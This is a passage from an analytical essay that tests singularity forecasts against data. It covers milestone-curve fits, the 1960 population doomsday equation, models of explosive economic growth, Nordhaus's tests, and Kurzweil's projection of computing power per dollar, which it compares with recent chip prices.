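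Modis also argues that all natural growth eventually becomes logistic. That may be true, but it does not show when growth will start to slow. He tried to estimate this from Kurzweil's "knee", which he placed at 3 to 28 percent of the final ceiling in the examples of population, oil and transistors. If the milestones had reached their knee, as Kurzweil believed, they would keep speeding up until around 2020, when one would arrive every half year. An exponential has no definite knee, so this was an unreliable way to find the ceiling.

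*The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) fits a curve to 14 milestones, from the control of fire to artificial intelligence, which it dates to 2023. The last four gaps between milestones are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The curve peaks at milestone 13.71, or about 2015, just beyond the thirteenth and last gap. In the 2002 fit, the peak also fell just beyond the last gap. The two lists of milestones differ, but the supposed turning point has moved about 25 years later, roughly the time that passed between the two fits. The latest gap is the shortest of all, so the decline is still a forecast.

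### What would tell the readings apart

The readings differ on how many milestones should follow the Internet, which Modis dates to 1995. Korotayev's row in the table comes from applying his formula step by step, a more literal use than he endorses.

| Reading | Expected milestones after 1995 |
|---|---|
| Modis's exponential fit | 2008, 2015, 2018, and all the rest by about 2020 |
| Korotayev's hyperbola, taken literally | About 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, and all the rest by 2029 |
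| Schmidhuber's halving intervals | 2020, 2030, 2035, and all the rest by 2040 |
| Modis's logistic fit of 2002 | 2033, then about 2078 |

In 2012, Modis noted that the exponential pattern called for more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole 20th century. Twenty years after his first forecast, he reported that none of the three milestones the exponential fit required by 2018 had appeared. The exponential fit has failed by any reasonable count, but his logistic curve was wrong too. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis counted AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet. The exponential fit had predicted a gap of 13 years before the next milestone and the logistic curve 38, but AI arrived after 28. Schmidhuber's date of 2020 was closer than either.

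Modis now expects the next milestone around 2050, and his latest curve implies a wait of about 35 years after that. Several developments as important as the Internet before 2040 would be strong evidence against his forecast, and if only one occurred by 2050, that would be evidence against the accelerating series. The test is fair only if people agree beforehand on what qualifies, because someone who counts the smartphone and gene editing as milestones can already find more since 1995 than Modis does.

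Schmidhuber's suggestion about memory needs a different test, which can be done now. If the pace of change really rose, events before 1850 should be spaced in much the same way in lists from 1850 and 2000, and the events in both lists should converge on the same date. If memory creates the pattern, the events in each list should converge on the time it was written. Old chronicles and encyclopaedias could supply the earlier lists.

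## Population, economic output and explosive growth

Unlike lists of milestones, measures of population and economic output don't depend on what their compiler thinks is important. Anyone can in principle count people and add up the value of what they make. Both population and output grew faster and faster over thousands of years, and both fit a hyperbola well enough that several researchers have calculated when the curve would reach infinity. The most famous of these dates is Friday, 13 November 2026, which has just passed.

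### The doomsday equation

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* with that date as its title. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. In the fitted equation, N becomes infinite at t = 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, plus or minus 5.5 years.

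When animals compete for food, a larger population usually means slower growth per head. Von Foerster and his colleagues based their formula on the idea that people are different because they communicate, and so can act together as if they were a single player in a game against nature. They supposed that a larger population would be better at this game, so they let the growth rate per person rise with some power of the population N and used the data to find the power. Written as dN/dt = kN^r, their result gives a growth exponent r of about 2.01, well into the hyperbolic range. With that exponent, each doubling takes about half of the time left before doomsday.

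The paper was partly a joke. It argued that technology had always managed to feed people and would continue to, so our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death". The fit was serious, though, and the formula forecast well for a while. The table's population figures up to 1990 come from Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Population (billions) |
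|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1500 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that as late as 1994, halfway between the paper and doomsday, there were still more people than the formula required. But the trend had broken some twenty years earlier. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that the growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved. The formula needed growth of 1.9 percent a year in the 1970s, which the world just about managed, and 2.4 percent in the 1980s, when actual growth was 1.8 percent. The total stayed above the formula's figure until the 1990s only because population had grown faster than required in the 1950s and 1960s.

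Population could not have followed the curve indefinitely, even if parents had kept wanting large families. Doing so would have required growth of 14 percent a year at the start of 2020 and 34 percent at the start of 2024. Women of childbearing age make up roughly a quarter of the population, so at the 2024 rate each would have needed to have more than one baby a year. But population growth slowed half a century before reaching any such limit, so the slowdown needs a separate explanation.

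### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for both the acceleration and its end. His basic model has two parts. In the first, technology limits population. Output depends on technology, A, and on the number of people, p, who work a fixed amount of land:

Y = Ap^α

Because α is less than 1, income per head falls as more people share the land. The population grows when income is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. Better technology therefore eventually supports more people at the same standard of living. If α is two thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people.

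In the second part, population drives technology. Each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to the number of people, with g standing for the inventiveness of each person:

(dA/dt)/A = gp

Combining the two parts gives the growth rate of population:

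(dp/dt)/p = gp/(1 − α)

A population twice as large grows twice as fast. This makes r equal to 2, almost exactly the value von Foerster and his colleagues had found by fitting a curve.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. Each extra billion people was associated with annual population growth about 0.52 percentage points higher, and growth at zero population was close to zero, as the model requires. That slope implies that population equals about 191 billion divided by the years remaining until it becomes infinite, close to the 179 billion in the doomsday formula. Some agreement is expected, since both fits describe the same history of world population.

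His second test compares separate societies instead of relying on the shape of one curve. These societies had no contact and so could not borrow one another's inventions. Those with more land, and therefore more people at the start, later had faster technological change and population growth. The model does not predict that populous countries will be richer today, because ideas now cross borders. Kremer notes that Belgium is rich because it can use technology from everywhere, not because it invented most of it.

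The result also holds under some diminishing returns to research. Suppose each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, so that the percentage gain from each invention keeps shrinking. The growth rate of population is then proportional to p^(2/3) instead of p, and population still reaches infinity in finite time.

In the fuller version of the model, the acceleration ends because population can grow only so fast. Once invention outpaces population growth, income per person starts to rise. This raises population growth at low incomes but lowers it at high incomes. Kremer's possible reasons for the decline include parents' time becoming more valuable and people spending longer in education. As population growth slows, so does growth in the number of potential inventors. Kremer published the model 25 years after population growth peaked, so it explains the slowdown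 only in hindsight. It does show that growth can stop accelerating without a famine or an environmental collapse.

### One curve or several jumps

Economic output might follow its earlier growth path for longer than population, because people now turn higher productivity into wealth instead of larger families. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson describes two million years of estimated world output as a few separate eras of steady exponential growth. He fitted two models to the estimates. One adds up four exponential curves, and the other, which he prefers, joins three exponential curves with transitions that can be sudden or gradual.

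| Era | Doubling time, sum of four curves | Doubling time, preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Transition to industry | 58 years | no separate era |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Both of Hanson's versions have an average error below 2 percent, while the best hyperbola has an error of 10 percent and goes to infinity in 2004. This comparison favours Hanson's approach more than it should, because each version has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has three.

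In the preferred version, each era grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson reasoned that if another jump of that size is possible, the economy could end up doubling every one to three weeks. His estimates of when this might happen are much less reliable. He assumed that the industrial era would last for as many doublings as one of the earlier eras. This gave him a handful of dates, three of which (1963, 1976 and 1996) had already passed.

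Hanson also checked what each version would have forecast in 1900. The sum of four curves predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The preferred version, which produces the forecast of doubling within weeks, did worse, predicting only 22-fold growth. Its industrial doubling time of 6.3 years also implies that growth is rising toward more than 11 percent a year, whereas world output took 19 years to double before 2019.

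David Roodman of the foundation Open Philanthropy returned to a single accelerating curve but added chance to it. Wars, plagues and lucky inventions push output off any smooth path, and a shock in one century affects the next. He models history as one draw from many possible histories in which growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger. In the technical paper *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he reports that most of the actual figures since 10,000 BC fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated figures.

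Chance greatly affects when output explodes in the simulations. In one of twenty simulated histories that began in 10,000 BC, output exploded by 3000 BC, while in others it had not exploded by AD 5000. When the simulations start from the real output of 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 2031 to 2063. The probability in the model that output never explodes is 1 in 10^69.

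That last number means little because it depends on the equation being right, and Roodman's own checks give reasons to doubt the equation. He fitted the model to the data up to each date and compared its forecast with the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 percent of the simulations, and all four figures since 1990 were low relative to the forecasts. If the model were correct, high and low surprises would be scattered at random. Instead, growth seems to come in long fast and slow spells, which fits Hanson's picture of separate eras better. A commenter in a forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, estimates that allowing for such spells would delay Roodman's explosion by at least 20 to 40 years, because the current spell is slow.

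Slow recent growth also pushes the date back. On the smooth curve through Roodman's data, growth would have been about 6 percent in 2019 and higher every year after that. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* implies actual growth of 2 to 3 percent. If output grew by 3 percent a year from 2019 to 2026, a curve of the same shape drawn through the new level would reach infinity nearly four years later than before, a delay of about half a year for each year of ordinary growth.

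### How much the ancient figures can show

For most of history, economists estimate output from population. They assume that nearly everyone lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so they multiply the number of people by a small and roughly constant income. Roodman's first entry, for example, is 4 million people at $400 each. The population figures are rough too. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones wrote in their 1978 atlas that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often," and that atlas is the main source for both Kremer's and Hanson's population figures from 10,000 BC onwards.

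A modest error in a population estimate can make growth appear to speed up when it actually slowed down. In Kremer's table, population rises from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. It doubled about every 1,850 years in the first period and every 1,130 years in the second, so growth seems to have sped up. If the population in AD 1 was really one and a half times as large, the doubling times become 1,670 and 2,030 years, and growth slowed down. Errors of this size are quite possible. The doomsday formula, which typically came within 7 percent of its authors' data, puts the population in AD 1 at only 95 million.

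Kremer has a partial answer. If a population estimate is too low by chance, growth after that date will look too fast, which produces false examples of small populations growing quickly. Random errors should therefore hide the relation he found, that larger populations grew faster, rather than create it. He also considered whether McEvedy and Jones had built this relation into their estimates, and decided they had not, because they thought in terms of sudden advances followed by plateaus. But a series of jumps could also produce the relation, so these arguments do little to distinguish a hyperbola from three or four exponentials. In a comment on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, someone who had built a statistical model of this kind conceded that the data are so bad that fancy mathematics may offer no more insight than a verbal debate.

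Growth clearly accelerated after 1700. Population growth rose from about 0.3 percent a year at the start of the 18th century to 2 percent in the 1960s, and output grew faster still. This acceleration could be the last stretch of a long hyperbola or a single jump. On a hyperbola, growth should keep speeding up unless something blocks it, and Kremer's model includes the obstacle that did. If the Industrial Revolution was a separate jump, another jump would need its own cause, and the old figures cannot be used to predict when it would happen.

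### Machines in place of people

Machines that can do human work might provide such a cause or restore the old one. In Kremer's model, more output supports more people, who have more ideas, which raise output further. Falling birth rates broke this loop because higher output no longer led to more people. AI could restore it, because factories can turn output into more machines even if the population doesn't grow. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* accepts that population growth will probably stay slow but notes that this limit might not apply if machines can substitute for human labour.

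Roodman gives a simple example of how strong the restored loop could be. One unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology together produce one unit of output. Investment over a generation then doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much in the next generation, so each input rises by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Tripling every input raises output ninefold, to 36, compared with a fourfold rise in the first generation, and the growth factor keeps rising in later generations.

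The example only works if spending more output produces more workers, which stopped being true of people as they grew richer. Standard growth models avoid the explosion in another way. In Robert Solow's, the best known, technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates that do not depend on output, and those rates limit the growth of everything else. Roodman points out that fixing technology's growth rate means assuming that a rich society invents no faster than a poor one.

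Some newer models apply the loop to AI research alone. Ord describes a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which AI can do research as well as people can. Research labour equals computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so better software immediately adds to the workforce that improves it. Software efficiency can then grow hyperbolically even when new ideas get harder to find. However, this would not automatically speed up farms, power stations or hospitals.

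Output becomes infinite in Roodman's equations only if every invention spreads around the world instantly. Real inventions take time to spread, and any delay keeps output finite. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up faster than nature replaces them, output exploded and then collapsed. Open Philanthropy's report uses a more practical threshold, discussing AI that would make world output grow by 20 to 30 percent a year, about ten times the current rate.

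### Tasks that stay slow

The main economic argument against explosive growth is that machines may speed up most tasks but not all of them. Suppose a product costs $100 to make, with $90 going to tasks machines can take over and $10 to tasks that still need people. The maker needs both kinds of task in fixed proportions.

| Machine tasks become cheaper by a factor of | Cost of the product | Output per dollar, compared with the start | Slow tasks' share of the cost |
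|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | $19 | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100 | $10.90 | 9.2 | 92% |
| 1,000 | $10.09 | 9.9 | 99% |
| no limit | $10 | 10 | 100% |

The first tenfold improvement raises output per dollar more than fivefold. The next adds about 74 percent, and the one after that only 8 percent. Once a task costs almost nothing, making it cheaper saves little, so the tasks that improve slowly come to dominate costs and limit growth. The economist William Baumol described the same pattern in the 1960s for services, where productivity rises slowly and prices therefore rise relative to those of manufactured goods. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the argument to AI in 2017.

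Slow tasks could speed up over time. If AI halved the remaining $10 every ten years, the ceiling on output per dollar would double every ten years, or grow about 7 percent a year. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it is exponential growth, so output would never become infinite. An explosion would require machines to take over the remaining tasks at an ever faster pace, or to do all of them.

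The table assumes that producers cannot replace a slow task with a fast one. In practice they have some choice, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. When an input becomes cheaper, its share of spending rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) shows that this number can determine whether growth explodes. If it is above 1, computers and software take over production and growth keeps accelerating, but if it is below 1, growth falls towards the rate of the slow inputs.

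In Nordhaus's simulation, labour is constant, information technology improves by 10 percent a year and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25. Growth seems to change little for decades, but becomes extremely rapid after about 70 years. Capital ends up with almost all income, yet wages are also rising by 200 percent a year in year 80, because total income grows faster than labour's share of it shrinks.

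Energy need not be a permanent bottleneck either. Nordhaus calculates that the electricity needed for a given amount of computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a 1940s computer. The energy needed for a given amount of physical work has not fallen comparably.

Consumers can also hold growth back by spending their savings from cheap goods on expensive ones. Nordhaus looked at American spending from 1929 to 2012 and found that products whose relative prices fell tended to lose a little of their share of spending to the slow sectors. In a group of well-measured industries, this reduced consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, mostly because of petrol.

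### Nordhaus's tests

If information technology were taking over production, the signs should appear in ordinary economic statistics. Nordhaus listed six such signs and checked them against US data. The figures here are from Nordhaus's 2015 working paper; the journal article appeared in 2021.

| Test | What an approaching singularity predicts | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Productivity | Growth speeds up | Average growth of 1.3 percent a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight decline |
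| 2. Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100 percent | Rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 |
| 3. Price of capital goods relative to wages | Falls ever faster | Fell by 1.5 percent a year in the 1990s and 0.5 percent after 2000 |
| 4. Capital per unit of output | Rises rapidly | Fell slowly |
| 5. Information technology's share of capital | Rises towards 100 percent | Rose overall, though the share of computers and similar equipment fell after 1990 |
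| 6. Real wages | Rise ever faster | Rose by 2 percent a year in the 1990s and 1.1 percent after 2000 |

Only tests 2 and 5 supported a singularity. Nordhaus extended both trends to estimate when the share of capital, or of information technology within capital, would reach 80 percent, the level at which growth passes 20 percent a year in his simulation. The trend in test 2 reaches that level around 2100, give or take 20 years, and the trend in test 5 takes more than a century.

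Recent evidence has changed the result of test 5 the most. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of US output. All other private investment fell from 16.8 percent of output in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Information equipment and data centres therefore make up about 13 percent of new private investment. The share that Nordhaus measured will rise less than this suggests, because the existing stock of buildings and machines changes much more slowly and chips wear out or become outdated within a few years.

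Test 1 still fails. US productivity growth has picked up, but *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, concludes that most of the increase came before generative AI could have caused it. The paper also finds small, mixed effects on the labour market, which do not support test 6. Prices have recently moved the wrong way for test 3, because the rush to build data centres has made memory chips more expensive. The shortage could end once manufacturers add capacity, so it is weaker evidence than a long-term trend.

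Even if the statistics miss the benefits of free digital services, those benefits appear too small to change growth much. To estimate them, Nordhaus assumed that 245 million American adults spend an hour and a half online each day, a third of it for personal purposes, and that each personal hour is worth $9 more than what they would otherwise have done. He reports a total of $135 billion, but his assumptions imply about $400 billion. Even the larger figure, spread over the 20 years from 1995, would add only about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth.

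A more serious weakness of the tests is that they extend past trends, which depend on how well earlier machines could replace people. A spreadsheet can replace some of an accountant's work, but an AI agent that does the whole job would raise the elasticity itself, so decades of data on spreadsheets are little help in predicting its effects. The tests also look for only one mechanism. As the blog post *Failed Singularity Model* notes, growth in Nordhaus's model accelerates even though innovation never speeds up. A boom that began with AI doing research could start without capital's share of income first rising for decades. The results are good evidence that no such takeover was under way by 2014, but they are little help in predicting when one could begin.

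### The AI boom in US output

AI is already a large part of American investment. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of US output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. Furman cautioned that the economy would probably still have grown without the boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other industries would have grown more.

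Furman took such effects into account in an estimate of November 2026. He used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to compare the actual economy with one in which data-centre investment had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above that trend by 1.3 percent of output, but output was only about 0.3 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, mainly because about three quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which add to other countries' output. Including the rise in share prices, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, raises the estimated effect to about 0.6 percent.

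Other estimates are higher. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, credits AI-related investment with about 1.3 percentage points of recent growth, as EconoTimes (2026) reported. Furman also cautions in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to produce small responses, partly because its estimates come from calm periods.

Furman's figures cover only the demand the boom creates. Building data centres employs people and uses materials, as building railways did, whether or not the finished centres prove useful. An economic explosion would have to come from the supply side, with AI raising what a given number of people and machines can produce. Furman left that effect out of his simulation. He thinks it is beginning to appear, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

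The US figures also understate the effect on world output, which Hanson and Roodman tried to explain. An imported chip adds nothing to American output but adds to output in the country that made it. Even so, the entire $840 billion a year is less than 1 percent of world output, which exceeds $100 trillion a year. Growth of 20 percent in a year would require more than $20 trillion of additional output.

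## Computing power per dollar in Kurzweil's projection and in fact

The price of computing is Kurzweil's most testable evidence, and he derived the date of 2045 from it. He fitted a curve to the known speeds and prices of machines. The curve gives the computing power per dollar for every year, so anyone can now compare his forecast with what a dollar actually buys.

### The 49 machines

For his 2001 essay, Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, for 49 famous calculators and computers from across the 20th century. The machines cover all five of his hardware technologies, from the calculators used in the 1890 and 1900 US censuses to personal computers. They include the vacuum-tube computer CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election and the transistor computers used in the first space launches.

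Kurzweil's points for computing power per dollar curved upwards on a logarithmic scale instead of forming a straight line. He estimated that the doubling time was three years from 1910 to 1950 and two years from 1950 to 1966, before it fell to one.

A speaker in STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024), a talk transcript from a Stanford entrepreneurship centre, explains that the points mark the machines with the best price-performance of their day, and that machines offering less computing power per dollar would fall below them. This is a fair way to chart the best performance available. Defining one "calculation" for both a census tabulator and a PC is harder, but even a tenfold error is small next to a rise of more than 14 powers of ten. The shortening of the doubling time is more sensitive to such errors. If Kurzweil's curve were ten times too high in 1910, the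 average doubling time from then to 1950 would be 2.3 years instead of 2.8, and much of the early acceleration would disappear.

### The fitted formula

Kurzweil fitted this formula to the machines and used it in both the essay and the book:

C = 10^(6 × 3.4^((t − 1900)/100) − 11)

C is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, and t is the calendar year. In 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11, or −5. The first term grows by a factor of 3.4 each century, so in 2000 the exponent is 20.4 − 11, or 9.4. Because part of the exponent grows exponentially, the curve is a double exponential.

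| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 10^9.4 | 14 months |
| 2023 | 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2026 | 10^17 | 10.5 months |
| 2045 | 10^24.4 | 8 months |

From 2000 onwards, the essay's projection counts the simple arithmetic of neural networks, which Kurzweil expected to cost at least 100 times less than conventional calculation, especially on partly analogue circuits. A conventional processor offering 10^14 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023 would therefore still have been consistent with the projection. Kurzweil estimated that this factor was worth about six years of progress.

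### What $1,000 buys now

A chip's speed depends on its precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. Conventional scientific work mostly needs 32 or 64 bits, while AI systems often manage with 16, 8 or even 4, and halving the bits usually doubles the speed. To account for this, the research group Epoch AI measures speed in bit-operations per second, which is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each. Its *Chip performance per dollar* reports that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 560 billion bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 trillion by the end of 2025. Dividing these figures by 16 or 8 gives operations per second at that precision, which can be compared with Kurzweil's figure.

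Ordinary graphics cards were better value in 2023. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a forum post defending Kurzweil's curve, gives the price and speed of AMD's RX 7600, and a commenter gives the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's RTX 4090.

| Date and hardware | Precision | Operations per second for $1,000 | Shortfall against the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023, average AI chip | 16-bit | 3.5 × 10^13 | 310 times |
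| 2023, AMD RX 7600 | 32-bit | 7.9 × 10^13 | 140 times |
| 2023, Nvidia RTX 4090 | 8-bit | 4.1 × 10^14 | 26 times |
| End of 2025, average AI chip | 16-bit | 8.8 × 10^13 | 1,300 times |
| End of 2025, average AI chip | 8-bit | 1.8 × 10^14 | 630 times |
| End of 2025, Google TPU v6e | 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^14 | 240 times |

US prices have nearly doubled since 2000, so converting to Kurzweil's dollars would cut each shortfall by almost half. But other parts of the comparison make the shortfalls look too small. Kurzweil priced complete computers, whereas these prices cover only the chip or card, and the speeds are theoretical peaks. The Google figure also leaves out the profit margin that Nvidia's customers pay, because it uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners.

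With the allowance of 100, the RX 7600 comes close to the projection for 2023. But chip makers have since built the special circuits for neural networks that Kurzweil had in mind, so there is no need to assume their benefit. On the RTX 4090, these circuits are about eight times as fast at 8 bits as the card's general-purpose circuits are at 32 bits. The 8-bit rows already include that gain, and multiplying them by 100 would count it twice. At 16 bits, the average chip of late 2025 offers what the formula gives for 2016, and even the full allowance would not bring it up to the curve.

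The gap is also widening. In Kurzweil's formula, computing power per dollar more than doubles in 2026, but Epoch AI finds that it has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90 percent range for that estimate is wide, from 36 to 66 percent a year, because progress was uneven. Performance per dollar hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market.

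Growth is slower when measured over a longer period. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 NVIDIA data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025. Without adjusting for inflation, performance per dollar rose by 41 percent a year at 16 bits, doubling every 2 years, and by 31 percent a year at 32 bits, doubling every 2.5 years. Epoch AI had earlier estimated similar doubling times of 2.1 years for machine-learning chips and 2.5 years for graphics chips in general.

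### Is it only a pause between technologies?

The 2023 forum post argues that such figures cover too short a period and capture only one technology's rise along an S-curve. It adds that anyone who had projected an ordinary exponential over a decade in the past century would have guessed too low. If the long-term curve continued, computing would become roughly 1,000 times cheaper by 2030, compared with ten times under an ordinary exponential.

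So far, growth has matched the lower forecast. Computing power per dollar in Epoch AI's series rose 2.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, or about two and three-quarter years. At a steady rate, a tenfold gain in seven years requires a 2.5-fold gain over that period, and a thousandfold gain requires a 15-fold gain. A new technology could still arrive before 2030, but to meet the higher forecast it would also have to make up for the shortfall so far.

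The slowdown has also lasted too long to be a lull within one generation of chips. A former chip designer replied to *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* that a 100-fold gain per dollar took six years from 1997, nine years from 2003 and eleven years from 2012. Those figures imply doubling times of about 11, 16 and 20 months, so Kurzweil was fitting his curve when growth was unusually fast.

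In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil noted that computing per dollar had risen a billion-fold since his student days and predicted another billion-fold gain within 25 years, which would mean doubling every ten months. In 2024, he wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. Under the formula, the increase would have been about 220,000-fold by 2023. At the pace he now reports, computing per dollar would rise 440,000-fold in 25 years instead of a billion-fold.

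Kurzweil's 2024 book has a new chart, starting in 1939, whose trend he describes as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. He calculates that a dollar buys 1.6 trillion times as much computing as in 1959, an average doubling time of 19 months over 64 years. This strongly supports exponential growth across several changes of hardware, but it does not support the second exponential.

Kurzweil's doubling time of 16 months is still shorter than the roughly two years in the other records. He charts the best value available at each date rather than the average purchase, and differences in numerical precision may matter too. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia's popular estimates of its own progress compare 16-bit speeds on old chips with 4-bit speeds on new ones, which nearly doubles the apparent growth.

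### How much computing a brain does

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023. He estimated that power at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection.

In the book he used 10^16, his estimate for reproducing what each region of the brain does without copying every cell. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives 10^19 for simulating every neuron and connection in detail, because each signal then takes about 1,000 calculations. According to the blogger polymath07 (2024), the 2024 book lowers the estimate to 10^14. These figures are all estimates, and a commenter on the forum post thought the essay's 200 calculations per second was at least ten times too high.

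The highest estimate is 100,000 times the lowest, but if the formula holds, computing power reaches the two only 15 years apart. The formula gives 10^14 in 2017, 10^16 in 2023 and 10^19 in 2032. Kurzweil was right that an error of several powers of ten would move the date only a little.

When growth is slower, the same error shifts the projected date by more years. If performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, each tenfold increase takes 5.6 years instead of about three. At that rate, starting from the average AI chip of late 2025 at 16-bit precision, $1,000 would buy 10^14 operations per second in 2026, 10^16 in 2038 and 10^19 in 2055. The lower brain estimate therefore gives almost exactly the original date, because it sets a target 100 times lower.

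### Where 2045 comes from

The derivation of 2045 adds a forecast of spending. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs it from the book as follows:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10^17 calculations per second.
2. By 2030 the world spends $1 trillion a year on computing, up from somewhat more than $100 billion when Kurzweil wrote.
3. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so the computers built each year perform at least 10^26 calculations per second. Ten billion human brains at 10^16 each perform the same number.
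4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations per second. The computers built each year then perform 10^35, a billion times as many as all human brains.

Kurzweil places the singularity at the last step because he does not think the machines of the early 2030s would expand human intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts finds this puzzling, because it might well be disruptive already if industry were adding the equivalent of all living human brains each year.

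Kurzweil's projected date applies only to hardware. He accepted that hardware is necessary but not sufficient, and expected the software to come from studying the brain, since the resolution of scanning tools was doubling every year. He did not calculate when that work would be finished.

The figure of 10^26 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2045 does not quite follow from Kurzweil's own curve either. His formula gives 10^24.4 for that year, about 40 times too few, and does not reach 10^26 until 2049, which is also the year given in the book's appendix.

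The next table uses Kurzweil's figures of 10^16 for the brain and $1 trillion a year for spending, but starts from the 16-bit computing power that $1,000 bought at the end of 2025.

| Doubling time from 2026 | One brain for $1,000 | Yearly production equals all human brains | Yearly production is a billion times all human brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2033 | 2036 | 2066 |
| 16 months | 2035 | 2040 | 2079 |
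| 1.7 years | 2038 | 2043 | 2094 |
| 2 years | 2040 | 2046 | 2106 |
| 2.5 years | 2043 | 2051 | 2126 |

To meet the 2045 date, performance per dollar would have to double every six months from now on. Using 8-bit arithmetic brings each date forward by one doubling. The allowance of 100 and the lower brain estimate would each bring the dates forward by almost seven doublings, or 13 years if each doubling takes two years. At that pace, applying both would still put the billion-fold threshold around 2080.

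The last column is so sensitive because its milestone is 40 doublings away, while one brain for $1,000 is only seven away. The slower trend delays one chosen quantity of hardware by 50 or 60 years, but nobody has shown that a singularity requires that quantity. A critic who takes slow progress in chips as proof that powerful AI is far off would therefore make a mistake similar to Kurzweil's.

### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

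Total computing power has grown much faster than computing power per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, or doubling every nine months. This could easily be mistaken for confirmation of Kurzweil's curve, because his formula for computing power per dollar has a doubling time of ten and a half months in 2026.

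Most of this growth comes from spending. Buyers spent about $3.8 billion on the chips in Epoch AI's price data in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Spending rose 16-fold and performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the total performance bought rose 40-fold. Spending also accounts for most of the growth in AI training. The computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year.

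Kurzweil did expect spending to rise, and his figure of a trillion dollars a year by 2030 no longer looks excessive, since American data-centre investment alone is about $840 billion a year. But spending cannot keep growing this fast for long. If the computing power of chips sold each year kept growing 2.5-fold annually and performance per dollar kept growing by 49 percent, yearly production would reach a billion times the computing power of all human brains around 2058. Spending on chips would have to grow by 68 percent a year, and it would pass today's world output before 2040. After that, total computing could grow only about as fast as chips got cheaper and the economy expanded.

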